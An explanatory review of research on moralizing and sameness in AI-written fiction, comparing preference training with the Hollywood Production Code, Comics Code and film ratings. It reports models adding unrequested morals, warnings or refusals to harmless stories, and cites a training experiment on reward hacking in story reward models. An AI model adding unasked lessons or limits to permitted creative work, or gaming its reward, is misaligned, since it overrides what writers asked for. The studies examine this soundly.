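# Moralizing and sameness in AI-written fiction, and what the film and comics codes show

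## What do preference training, moralizing and content codes mean?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write short stories, scripts and chapters of novels. Researchers who have compared this fiction with human fiction report that it contains more explanation of its own themes and that the stories are more alike. Many people suspect that both traits come from preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people or automated graders rate higher. Moral pressure on popular stories is older than AI. For decades in the twentieth century, American film studios, comic-book publishers and television broadcasters worked under rules, written by their own trade associations, on what a story could show and often on how it had to end.

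An invented example makes the difference in endings visible. Two brothers, Pat and Col, run a window-cleaning business from one van. On the morning of Col's wedding Pat, the best man, finds a notebook under the driver's seat and learns from it that Col has been taking money out of the business for two years. One version ends like this:

> Pat put the notebook back under the seat and drove to the church. At the lights he felt in his jacket for the rings.

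Another version goes on:

> Pat put the notebook back under the seat and drove to the church. At the lights he felt in his jacket for the rings. He understood now that trust was worth more than money, and that he could free himself only by forgiving his brother. When the lights changed he was smiling.

Pat does the same things in both versions. In the shorter one, a reader cannot tell whether he has forgiven Col, is waiting until the party is over or has lost his nerve. The longer one makes this clear and states the lesson. Stating a lesson is not a fault in itself, since fables end on a moral and a parent who asks for a bedtime story about forgiveness may want one. Moralizing, or didactic writing, here means stating or enforcing a lesson that the request did not ask for, through the narrator's comments, the dialogue or the way the plot turns out.

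### How an assistant is made

A developer first trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model, which only continues the text it is given. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more quiz questions, because quiz questions usually come in lists. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a real base model with an assistant. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms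 and stopped.

This makes it hard to compare base models with assistants as storytellers. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, left the base model out of their study because it wrote incoherent stories and exceeded the word limit in early trials. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, avoided this problem by having every model continue the opening of an existing story. But the base model received only the story text, while the later versions also received an instruction, which may explain part of any difference between them.

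Post-training is everything the developer does after training the base model, and it usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to make each next token of those answers more probable. By imitating the examples, the model picks up the habit of answering, as well as their format and phrasing. If the examples include stories, it can also pick up the way those stories end.

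In preference training, a judge compares two answers to the same request and marks one as better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses many of these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by how much a judge would like them. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the preferred and rejected answers, as the engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Lambert treats the two methods as solutions to the same mathematical problem.

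He also describes this stage as largely a matter of style, and as the source of the warm, reliable manner that users now expect from an assistant. This is one reason to suspect that it affects fiction. Another is that judges compare whole answers, so a judge who picks the longer ending for Pat and Col leaves no record of whether the moral, the smile or the extra length decided it. If judges even slightly prefer stories whose meaning is spelled out, training can pick up that preference and strengthen it, although nobody decided that stories should have morals. Whether judges do have this preference has to be settled by evidence.

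An answer can also be labeled "preferred" without a person having chosen it. The DPO data for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, included 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote every preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). No one compared the answers in those pairs; the developers assumed that the larger model's would be better. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged the answers in another part of the data. If such data favors stories with morals, that preference could therefore come from other language models as easily as from the public.

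The remaining stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks the result, and training reinforces whatever led to correct results. Verma points out that the model cannot flatter such a checker, though the checker may still check the wrong thing. No program can verify that a story is good, so this stage probably affects fiction mainly as a side effect. However, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, extended their reinforcement learning beyond checkable tasks to general conversation, where many requests have no single right answer.

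Olmo 3 is useful for research on fiction because its developers released the model as it stood after each stage of training. Anyone can give the same story prompt to each of these releases and see where the writing changes, which is impossible when a developer publishes only the finished assistant. The first 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days to train, with about 47 spent on the base model and nine on post-training. If post-training does reshape fiction, it does so in a small share of the training time.

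### Five things that need separate measurements

Complaints about assistant-written fiction often don't distinguish between a stated theme, a forced happy or just ending, softened villains, a warning or refusal outside the story, and sameness across stories. The example of the brothers in the van can illustrate each of these.

The longer ending above states its theme, and how openly a story does this can be measured. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer 304 fixed questions about each of 61,608 stories, some by published human authors and the rest by five AI models. One question is how explicit the story's themes and morals are, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another is whether the narrator comments on the theme from outside the characters' view, which distinguishes moralizing by the narrator from moralizing by a character.

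Suppose that Col breaks down at the altar, confesses and pays everything back. No sentence states a lesson, but the plot still conveys one. This forced ending is both happy and just, whereas if the police led Col out of the church, it would be just without being happy. Existing measures capture only some of this. Russell and colleagues record whether the protagonist's choices or outside events bring about the resolution, and whether it consists in someone reaching understanding or acceptance. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written stories were uniformly positive in feeling and less intense than human ones. But a story can be cheerful throughout without rewarding virtue at the end, so a study of tone cannot substitute for a study of endings.

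Col might also turn out to have taken the money for their mother's operation. The theft would stay in the plot, but Col would no longer be much of a villain. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested something close to this by asking models to play 800 existing characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Other models then marked down each departure from the character's listed traits. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but good characters and merely selfish ones. Models often replaced scheming with plain aggression, so a villain can become less cunning without becoming nicer. The test covers single characters in given scenes, not villains that a model invents and has to carry through a whole plot.

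A warning or refusal is separate from the story. For example, an assistant might decline to write about theft between brothers, or write the story and add a note recommending a lawyer. The user can delete that note without changing the plot. Refusals are easy to count, but a researcher who looked only at them would learn little about the stories the models did write, including how they end. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the five models declined 24 of 51,360 requests, about one in 2,100. Those requests were based on the premises of published short stories, and prompts chosen to test a model's limits would probably be refused more often.

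Sameness, or homogenization, is a loss of variety across many stories, so it can't be seen in a single one. If a hundred users ask for a story about two brothers and stolen money, and eighty get one with a drive to the church and forgiveness at the traffic lights, each may be content with the result. Thennal D K and Hatzel therefore compare stories in sets of three. A judge reads one story, then two others, and picks the one whose narrative is closer to the first. Thousands of these choices show whose stories cluster together. But judgments of whole stories make it hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from the prompt. Every story in the example has two brothers because every user asked for them. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) looks at separate narrative features instead, so that a researcher can ask how far the prompt accounts for each one.

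All of these can vary independently. A model that gave every story a different moral would moralize without repeating itself. If it instead ended every story with a character pausing at traffic lights, and never explained why, it would be repetitive but not moralizing. Fixing one problem may not change the others.

### Codes, censors and ratings

A content code is a set of written rules that an industry adopts for itself on what its stories may show and how they must turn out. The rules on how stories turn out matter most for a comparison with moralizing, because they affect the plot. In 1930, Hollywood's trade association adopted the Production Code, also called the Hays Code after the association's president, Will Hays. The association enforced it strictly from 1934 and replaced it with ratings in 1968. American comic-book publishers adopted the Comics Code in 1954, and the last of them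 dropped it in 2011. The National Association of Broadcasters adopted the Television Code in 1951 and gave it up in 1983.

State censorship differs from an industry code in that the government holds the veto. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes a 1915 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld the government's power to block any film that a board of censors had not approved. The Court extended free speech protection to films in 1952, but some official censorship continued. Wittern-Keller (2009), in *Freedman v. Maryland (1965)*, reports that every remaining censoring state except Maryland stopped within two years of the 1965 ruling, and that Maryland continued until 1981. Film-makers therefore faced public censors and the industry's own code at the same time. The collated text in *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)* shows that for some years the Code included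 a list of words that "political censor boards" invariably cut.

How voluntary the codes were is debatable. A foreword to the Production Code from the 1940s calls the arrangement "purely voluntary". But according to a later brochure from the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA, 2010), which rates American films today, members of the film industry's trade association made nearly all American films and had to submit them for approval before distribution. The codes were private, but industries often adopted them to avoid something worse. Digital History's *Film Censorship* counts 22 state legislatures that considered censorship bills in 1922 alone, and traces the strict enforcement of 1934 to the threat of a Catholic boycott. According to History Matters' *Good Shall Triumph over Evil*, comic-book publishers wrote their code after a Senate subcommittee warned them that it would find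 "other ways and means" to protect children if self-regulation failed.

A rating system tells an audience what a work contains and whom it suits, but does not prescribe the plot. The board's task is to inform parents, and CARA's *Classification and Rating Rules* state that it does not determine what film-makers may include or aim to prescribe values. A rating can still influence a film, since a producer who wants a younger audience may cut a scene to get a milder label, but the producer makes that choice and the uncut film remains possible. In ordinary use, the terms are less distinct. MPAA's anniversary history, *G is for Golden* (2018), calls the regime before ratings "moralizing censorship", although the code was the association's own.

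If Pat and Col had appeared in a 1940s film, a state board could have banned it in that state. The Code's administrators could have sent the script back, because one of the Code's principles of plot ruled out stories that leave right and wrong in doubt, as the scene with Pat at the traffic lights does. A modern rating board would label the film and leave the scene in.

Preference training doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. A screenwriter under the Production Code could read the rule, argue with the office that applied it and sometimes write around it. There may be no written rule about how an AI assistant's stories should end. The assistant is trained on many judgments about which of two answers is better, and it becomes more likely to write one kind of story for everyone who asks. How do moral pressure from a rulebook and moral pressure from training each affect stories?

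## Do language models moralize more than human writers?

Complaints about moral endings are almost as old as chat assistants. For *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2023), 17 writers with formal training in creative writing wrote 30 stories with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. One writer complained that all its endings were very much "Here is the lesson learnt". Another received a passage in which a woman attacked by an alligator realizes that alligators are not monsters, just animals trying to survive, and asked for alligators that were "not kind but unreadable and neutral". A third rejected an outcome as moralistic and optimistic and wanted something cynical. These complaints don't show that people moralize less, because the study had no stories written without the model for comparison, and many users may not share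 these writers' literary tastes.

### Stated themes

Russell and colleagues made that comparison in *StoryScope*, starting with 10,272 short stories from published anthologies. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a prompt that could have led to each one. Five models then wrote a story from every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Apart from a few refusals, each premise therefore has six versions, one by a person and five by models.

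The researchers had another model, GPT-5.1, write the questions. It first summarized stories in a standard form, with headings such as characters, plot, setting and order of events, so that wording would matter less than content. It then compared the six versions of each of 100 premises and proposed multiple-choice questions that would bring out the differences. Three rounds gave 408 questions, and merging near-duplicates left 304. Gemini 3 Flash read every story, with the author's identity hidden, and answered every question about it.

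The researchers trained a classifier to separate human stories from model stories by the answers alone, then picked out about 30 answers that most influenced its classifications and differed from human stories in the same direction for all five models. This procedure picks out the largest differences, so we can learn little from it about how much human and model fiction have in common. Among the answers typical of models, a high score for explicit themes and morals ranked first. The table gives this result and some related ones, averaged across the five models.

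| Feature of the story | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitness of themes and morals, from 1 to 5 | 3.28 | 3.94 |
| Weight given to moral or philosophical questions, from 1 to 5 | 3.26 | 3.68 |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Dialogue serves as philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| Protagonist's choice brings about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
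| Protagonist's choices are morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |

About half of the human narrators explain the theme too. In a set with equal numbers of human and model stories, a story whose narrator explains the theme would come from a model about 60% of the time, so this clue alone is only slightly better than a coin toss. The classifier did much better because it combined many such clues. It used 257 questions about narrative and none about style, and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, was 93.2 out of 100.

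Models seem to have followed the workshop rule "show, don't tell" for feelings but not for meaning. Human authors conveyed emotion mainly by naming it in 29% of stories, compared with 8% for models. Models mostly used physical sensations and bodily metaphors in 81% of stories, compared with 38% for human authors. A human author might write that a character was afraid, where a model would describe a tightening chest. Narrators in human-written stories also addressed the reader more often.

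The models also differed from one another. Claude's stories escalated least and often closed with an epilogue. GPT-5.4 used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, and it left reconciliations partial or ambiguous more often than the other models did. Gemini wrote the tidiest endings but also the bleakest settings, which the scorer labeled bleak and oppressive in 88% of its stories.

These differences were small compared with the gap between models and people. Russell and colleagues treated each story's answers as coordinates and measured the distances between the average stories of the six sources. The two models farthest apart were separated by 6.0 units, while the model closest to the human average was 6.2 units from it. Human stories also varied more. Of the six versions of a premise, the human one was the most unusual 57.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Explicit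 morals therefore can't be a quirk of one company's model, although the distances reflect all kinds of narrative choices, not only moral ones.

The researchers tested whether improving the prose would remove the pattern. They took 278 stories by Gemini and had Gemini rewrite passages with faults such as clichés, redundant exposition and purple prose, guided by examples from professional writers. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9, so light editing leaves most of the narrative structure in place. But a classifier that uses 257 clues could still score well after losing several, so the result doesn't show whether the rewritten stories stated their morals as often.

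The prompts are the main weakness of the comparison. Russell and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to include each story's "essence / theme / style" in the prompt. In one sample prompt, a bioarchaeologist helps the police identify burned remains, and the story must show how the work permanently changes her view of the living and the dead. A model that ends that story with her reflections on mortality is partly following the prompt, so some of the 77% may not count as moralizing. The human authors had no such prompt and could leave the theme unstated.

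A separate problem is that Gemini 3 Flash was both the scorer and one of the five writers. Two people checked its scoring on 240 answers about 12 stories. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.91 between the model and one person, 0.77 between the model and the other, and 0.74 between the two people. These results are reassuring about the answers in general, but 12 stories are too few to show much about the scoring of any single question, including the one about morals.

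Published fiction is also an unusual baseline. Editors had already selected these stories, and they may have rejected or cut the preachy ones. But the collection also includes work by Dickens, Wilde and Poe, and older fiction like theirs may have raised the human rate of narrator commentary. Russell and colleagues show that five recent models explain their themes more than published authors do. An ordinary person writing a story from the same prompt might explain as much as the models.

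### Endings

The clearest test of how models end their plots is now old. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 819 plot summaries of recent, less famous films from Wikipedia. They changed the names and other identifying details, then gave GPT-4 only the altered title, the opening situation and the genre. This is a fairer test of endings than a prompt that describes the whole story, because GPT-4 had to invent its own.

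Sixteen annotators with backgrounds in English or story analysis sorted 440 of the human and GPT-4 summaries into seven shapes, according to how the main character's fortunes rose and fell. Three annotators read each summary, and their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.62. The main character's fortunes declined steadily in 14.6% of the human summaries and 1.3% of GPT-4's. They fell, recovered and fell again in 9.3% of the human summaries and 1.7% of GPT-4's, and rose steadily in 4.4% of the human summaries and 13.0% of GPT-4's. More than half of GPT-4's plots had the same shape, in which a character gets into trouble and then out of it. This was also the most common shape in the human summaries, but it made up a smaller share of them.

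GPT-4's stories also reached the major setback and the climax earlier than the human summaries did, and spent less time on them. Tian and colleagues suggest that this made the trouble feel less serious. The two sets differed most in emotion in the second half, where the human plots became darker and more tense.

Tian and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and compared its stories with human material from commercial films, not short stories. The story shapes show only whether characters end up well off, not whether they deserve to, so a thief who keeps the money and prospers would count as a rise. The study therefore found a preference for happy endings, but it could not detect a preference for endings in which characters get what they deserve.

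Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The prompt asked only for a "potential" story of a given nationality, about 1,500 words long. Most of the stories followed one plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town, learns that the community is losing its traditions or faces some other threat, and solves the problem by organizing a festival or similar event. Conflicts stay small and end in reconciliation. In one story set in Ghana, village elders worry that young people care only about smartphones and the city, until the protagonist teaches everyone the traditional dances.

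The moral in these stories comes through the plot, where roots and community are good and the busy city is a mistake. That is more specific than a happy ending. But Rettberg and Wigers had no human stories written to the same prompt, and asking for a "Norwegian story" or an "Angolan story" may encourage stories about national tradition. They also note that Hallmark's television films were highly uniform long before AI.

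One pair of stories in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) illustrates the difference. The human story, a winner in a flash-fiction competition, is about Tom, who drinks on a park bench. In the last lines quoted, he is drunk in a playground, shouting for a missing girl, while other parents hurry their children away. The researchers had GPT-4o reduce the story to a premise about a parent's guilt and then write a new story from that premise. In GPT-4o's story, Sam sits in an armchair with a bottle and a stuffed lion until he feels "a flicker of resolve" and thinks that he could honor the dead child by changing himself. The model added the resolve, since the premise mentioned only guilt and despair.

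Klinge and colleagues used only ten such pairs, and they asked readers about kitsch, not about endings. In their main study, readers judged the model's story to be the kitschier of the two 59.5% of the time. Among readers who took "kitsch" to mean emotionally charged writing, the figure was 85.1%. Yet readers generally enjoyed the model's stories more.

According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, a 2025 study by Bissell and colleagues found that human endings were more surprising than model endings and that readers preferred them. In *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, Nonaka and Perry (2025) mapped friendly and hostile relationships between characters in science fiction. Models wrote closely knit groups of friendly characters, while human stories had denser networks of hostility.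 Both results fit the idea that models avoid lasting trouble, but they don't prove it, because a predictable ending can be sad and a story about friendly characters can still end badly for them.

None of this newer work repeats the comparison by Tian and colleagues, which used human and model plots from the same starting points and judged who ends well. That judgment is also hard to make. In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had experts label the protagonists of 100 stories on eight contrasts, including whether the character's story reaches a clear resolution or stays open. Across all eight contrasts, the experts' kappa was 0.56, which is moderate agreement. If trained readers often disagree on such questions, a model's answers need careful checking.

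### Villains

Yi and colleagues used a benchmark called Moral RolePlay to measure how well models play bad characters. It sorts characters into four moral levels. The top level is for paragons such as Jean Valjean, the reformed convict of *Les Misérables*. The second is for people who mean well but have flaws or use questionable methods, and the third is for egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. The lowest is for villains who set out to do harm, such as the boy king Joffrey Baratheon. A model received a character's profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

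The models that acted as judges rated the severity of each departure from the character from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of all the ratings, M is the worst single rating, and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. The last term compensates for the greater chance of error in a longer scene. Two lapses of severity 4 over ten turns, for example, would give 5 − 4 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.1.

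The models' average score fell by 0.43 points from flawed but good characters to egoists, and by only another 0.09 from egoists to villains. In the seven models that could reason before answering, turning reasoning on did not improve their scores for villains.

A scene between two fantasy villains shows a typical failure. In the original novel, the scheming queen Maeve tries to seduce the suspicious king Erawan so that he will let her into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the encounter into a shouting match. Maeve hurled insults and gave away valuable information, while Erawan threatened and shoved her. GLM-4.6, the Chinese model with the best villain score, kept the two probing each other behind polite smiles. Neither of Claude's villains delivered a lesson, but such a change would hurt a plot that depends on deception.

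Yi and colleagues attribute the problem to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. Among villains, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness drew the heaviest penalties, which supports this explanation. But in their table of the ten most common traits, loyal characters drew heavier penalties than manipulative, cruel or selfish ones, among both egoists and villains. Safety training would hardly discourage loyalty. Some of the difficulty may come from portraying traits, good or bad, that matter only in relation to other people.

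Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, tested how well five open models played 211 characters, about half of them from well-known films and series and the rest newly invented. They wrote character profiles of similar length and detail to try to rule out the possibility that villains are simply more complicated to play. Immoral characters scored lower with every model, both in interviews and in longer scenes with several characters. A character's fame made little difference.

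They also rewrote some of the profiles to reverse the character's morality. In the two models tested, scores for the longer scenes fell by about 20 points when a good character became bad, but rose by only 2 to 3 points when a bad character became good. The direction of these changes supports the view that morality itself matters, but their uneven size suggests that something else may have contributed. Perhaps the rewritten villains were less coherent. The gap also appeared in the longer scenes, which were not scored on "toxicity control", a criterion in the interview test that might penalize a villain for being convincing. A check by human judges showed the same trend.

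Both benchmarks test whether a model can stay in character as a villain it is given. A model that writes its own story can avoid the problem by making the villain weak, remorseful or absent. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives an example in its list of story patterns penalized during training. A villain, official or skeptic confronts the protagonist and, within the same scene, gives up their position completely after a short speech, often in tears or awe. In another listed pattern, the plot turns into the founding and worldwide growth of a movement. These patterns match the forced endings that people complain about, but they come from one training experiment, which doesn't show how often other models or people write such scenes.

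### Harmless and sensitive topics

Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, found more moralizing on harmless topics than on sensitive ones, the opposite of what we would expect if moralizing were mainly a form of caution. Theirs was a small study of co-writing, in which a person develops a story or poem with an assistant over several messages. They held 24 conversations with Gemini 3 Flash, one for each combination of four literary forms and six topics. Three topics were sensitive (a serial killer, a narcissist and a virus) and three were harmless (people who age backward, a book that rewrites itself and making breakfast).

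At some point in each conversation, the user wanted the hero to realize that only a lie could save the day. The three authors then independently judged whether the model had added an unrequested moral lesson or ethical comment. By majority vote, it had done so in six of the 24 conversations (25%). The rate was 42% for harmless topics and 8% for sensitive ones.

In whole conversations, that is five of 12 against one of 12. If the six cases had fallen at random among the topics, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the difference could easily be luck. The judges often disagreed about what counted as moralizing (kappa = 0.446). They had also designed the test and held the conversations.

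The paper suggests that the model is brief and careful on sensitive topics, which leaves less room for commentary. Another possible reason is that a lie stands out more in a children's book about breakfast than in a novel about a serial killer. Either way, the result doesn't support the idea that moralizing is mostly a reaction to dangerous material. The 25% rate comes from conversations that all included a remark meant to provoke a moral response, so it doesn't reflect everyday use.

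### How well the five kinds are measured

The best evidence that language models moralize more than human writers is that they explain their stories' themes more. Russell and colleagues compared thousands of human stories with versions by five models and found a difference too large to be due to chance. The size of the difference is less certain because the prompts described the themes. Repeating the study with prompts that give only the characters and a situation, and with amateur as well as published writers, would show how much of the difference remains.

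Sameness is also well documented, both in *StoryScope* and in studies designed to measure it. There is good evidence on how models treat villains that someone else created. For villains that models invent, the evidence is still mostly individual examples, both on how models treat them and on whether they reform more often than human authors' villains.

Refusals were very rare in *StoryScope*. Warnings and advice around a story have had less attention, and the co-writing study counted them together with lessons inside the story. The evidence on endings is weakest. Only one of these studies directly compared happy and unhappy endings, and it used a model from 2023. None measured whether good characters are rewarded and bad ones punished. This seriously limits any comparison with the Production Code, which required films to balance wrongdoing with punishment, remorse or a voice for good.

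## How alike are the stories that models write?

Suppose a magazine asks for stories about a lost dog and receives ten good ones. Each has clear prose, a believable child and a moving last scene. But in all ten, the child gives up hope, hears barking from a lonely neighbor's house and agrees to share the dog. An editor who marked each story separately would give ten high marks, and the marks would not reveal the repetition. To find it, the editor has to compare the stories with one another, which means comparing 45 pairs.

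Researchers who compare models' stories also need human stories written from the same request, because some similarities come from the request itself, such as a lost dog that every writer was asked to include.

### Whole stories

Thennal D K and Hatzel took their human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts an idea and others reply with stories. They chose 44 prompts and two human stories for each, all 200 to 300 words long with at least 100 upvotes. The two writers in each pair had posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither had much chance to borrow from the other. Ten models then each wrote two stories for every prompt. Four were leading models of early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three were open models with about 30 billion parameters, and three were versions of the smaller Olmo 3 7B from successive stages of post-training.

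Human judges compared the stories in sets of three, all from the same prompt. They had to decide which of two stories was closer to the first in theme, plot and outcome, ignoring style, setting, names and length. One person in India and one in Nigeria judged each of 100 sets, and they agreed on 86. The table shows how often they picked a model's story over a human one.

| Story read first | Choice between | Model's story chosen | Sets |
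|---|---|---|---|
| By a model | The same model and a person | 100% | 7 |
| By a model | A different model and a person | 91% | 28 |
| By a person | A model and another person | 73% | 11 |

If it made no difference who wrote a story, each percentage would be around 50. The last row is the most surprising, though it covers only 11 sets. In it, a person's story was usually closer to a model's than to another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that leading models write something like the average story for a prompt. Such a story is fairly close to every human story, while two human stories may be further apart because they differ from it in opposite ways.

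Comparing all ten models required 53,240 sets of stories, too many for human judges, so the researchers had GPT-5 reduce each story to a short description of its theme, events and outcome. Another model turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The story whose embedding was closer to that of the first story was chosen as the more similar one, and this method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. When the first story came from a model, a human story was chosen in only 9% to 17% of its comparisons. For most models, a second story by the same model was chosen 80% to 90% of the time. When the first story came from a person, a second human story was chosen only 30.8% of the time.

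These figures compare each model with a group of people, because the two human stories for a prompt came from different writers. One person writing twice from the same prompt might also repeat an idea. Still, the group is the right comparison if many people will get their stories from a few models. GPT-5 is another possible source of error, because it contributed to all three automatic methods. Human judges also found a difference in the same direction, though, so a quirk of GPT-5 is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

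Thennal D K and Hatzel also tried two common ways of getting more variety. In negative prompting, they showed each model the earlier stories, including those by other models, and asked for a story as different from them as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but models' stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled human ones. They also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often, but only for the three Olmo 7B versions. This clearly helped only the version that had not yet gone through preference training.

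Both results come from a judge that decides which story is closer without measuring how close it is, so the models' stories could become much more varied and still be nearer to one another than to human stories. Neither method made the models' stories as varied as human ones, but either may have added more variety than these figures show.

### Events within the plot

In Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 finish the story 100 times, starting just before the policeman's answer. None of the endings resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. Sixteen mentioned a bakery, which might seem a nice local detail to someone who read only one ending.

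The researchers turned this observation into a score for how rarely a plot event recurs. They cut a story into short segments, and at each cut a model wrote 20 new continuations of the story so far. GPT-4 then checked how many of these contained an event like the one in a given later segment. If p<sub>j</sub> is that share for continuations that start after segment j, the score of segment i is

SG<sub>i</sub> = −(Σ λ<sup>j</sup> log p<sub>j</sub>) / (Σ λ<sup>j</sup>),

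where j runs from 1 to i − 1 and λ is 0.9. An event that turns up in half of the continuations from every cut scores about 0.7, and one that turns up in a twentieth of them scores 3.0. Early cuts count for more, because an event that a model produces after seeing only the opening is especially predictable.

Xu and colleagues scored stories based on 50 Reddit prompts and 50 summaries of television episodes. The human versions scored higher than GPT-4's and more than 6 points higher than Llama 3's. The researchers then scored some of Llama's stories against continuations by GPT-4. The scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit stories. They should have risen sharply if each model tended to repeat different events, so the two models were largely repeating the same ones.

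This score measures whether a model would reinvent a human author's plot, so a high score shows that a human story is unlike the models' stories. It doesn't show whether human stories are unlike one another. The comparisons between human stories by Thennal D K and Hatzel provide some evidence on that question, as does the finding in *StoryScope* that published human stories vary more than models' versions of them.

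Nearly all of this evidence is in English. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese web novels, a huge market with strong genre conventions. They adapted the folklorist Vladimir Propp's list of plot events in Russian folktales into 34 types, such as a fight, a departure or the arrival of a helper. Three models then continued the same opening five times each. All five continuations by ByteDance's model Doubao began with the same three events and ended with a helper appearing, the hero responding and the hero gaining an item or ability. Only the middle event varied, between memory loss and a fight.

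The other two models repeated themselves less. DeepSeek-R1 included a victory or defeat every time, but the events leading to it varied, and Qwen3 produced five different sequences. Ma and colleagues did not ask human authors to continue the same opening, and they found that human web novels follow set patterns too. Their study suggests that the sameness isn't confined to English, but the study is too small to show the extent of it in Chinese.

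### Different models, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that a user tired of one model's stories would find much difference in another company's. The researchers had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. Many of the requests called for something much shorter than a story, such as a motto, a product description or a metaphor. The researchers compared embeddings of the answers on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases.

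It is hard to know whether 0.8 is high. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this is only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measuring pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs for the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it does.

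Embeddings are also a rough guide to plot. Xu and colleagues asked four people whether pairs of plot segments matched. GPT-4's direct judgments had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs, compared with 0.50 for embeddings. In one test, Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each answer compared time to, instead of using embeddings. Across 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.

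People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often they would do so in reply to this request, so the similarity of the models' answers doesn't show that models are less imaginative than people. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small pilot with human participants because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) does compare models with people, but on product ideas. Across the five datasets it pools, ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were more alike than human ideas in every comparison.

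Rewording the request made models' metaphors slightly less alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. The improvement may not carry over to stories, where a model can change the central image and keep the plot.

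### Writers who take ideas from a model

Many people use a model for ideas and write the story themselves. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

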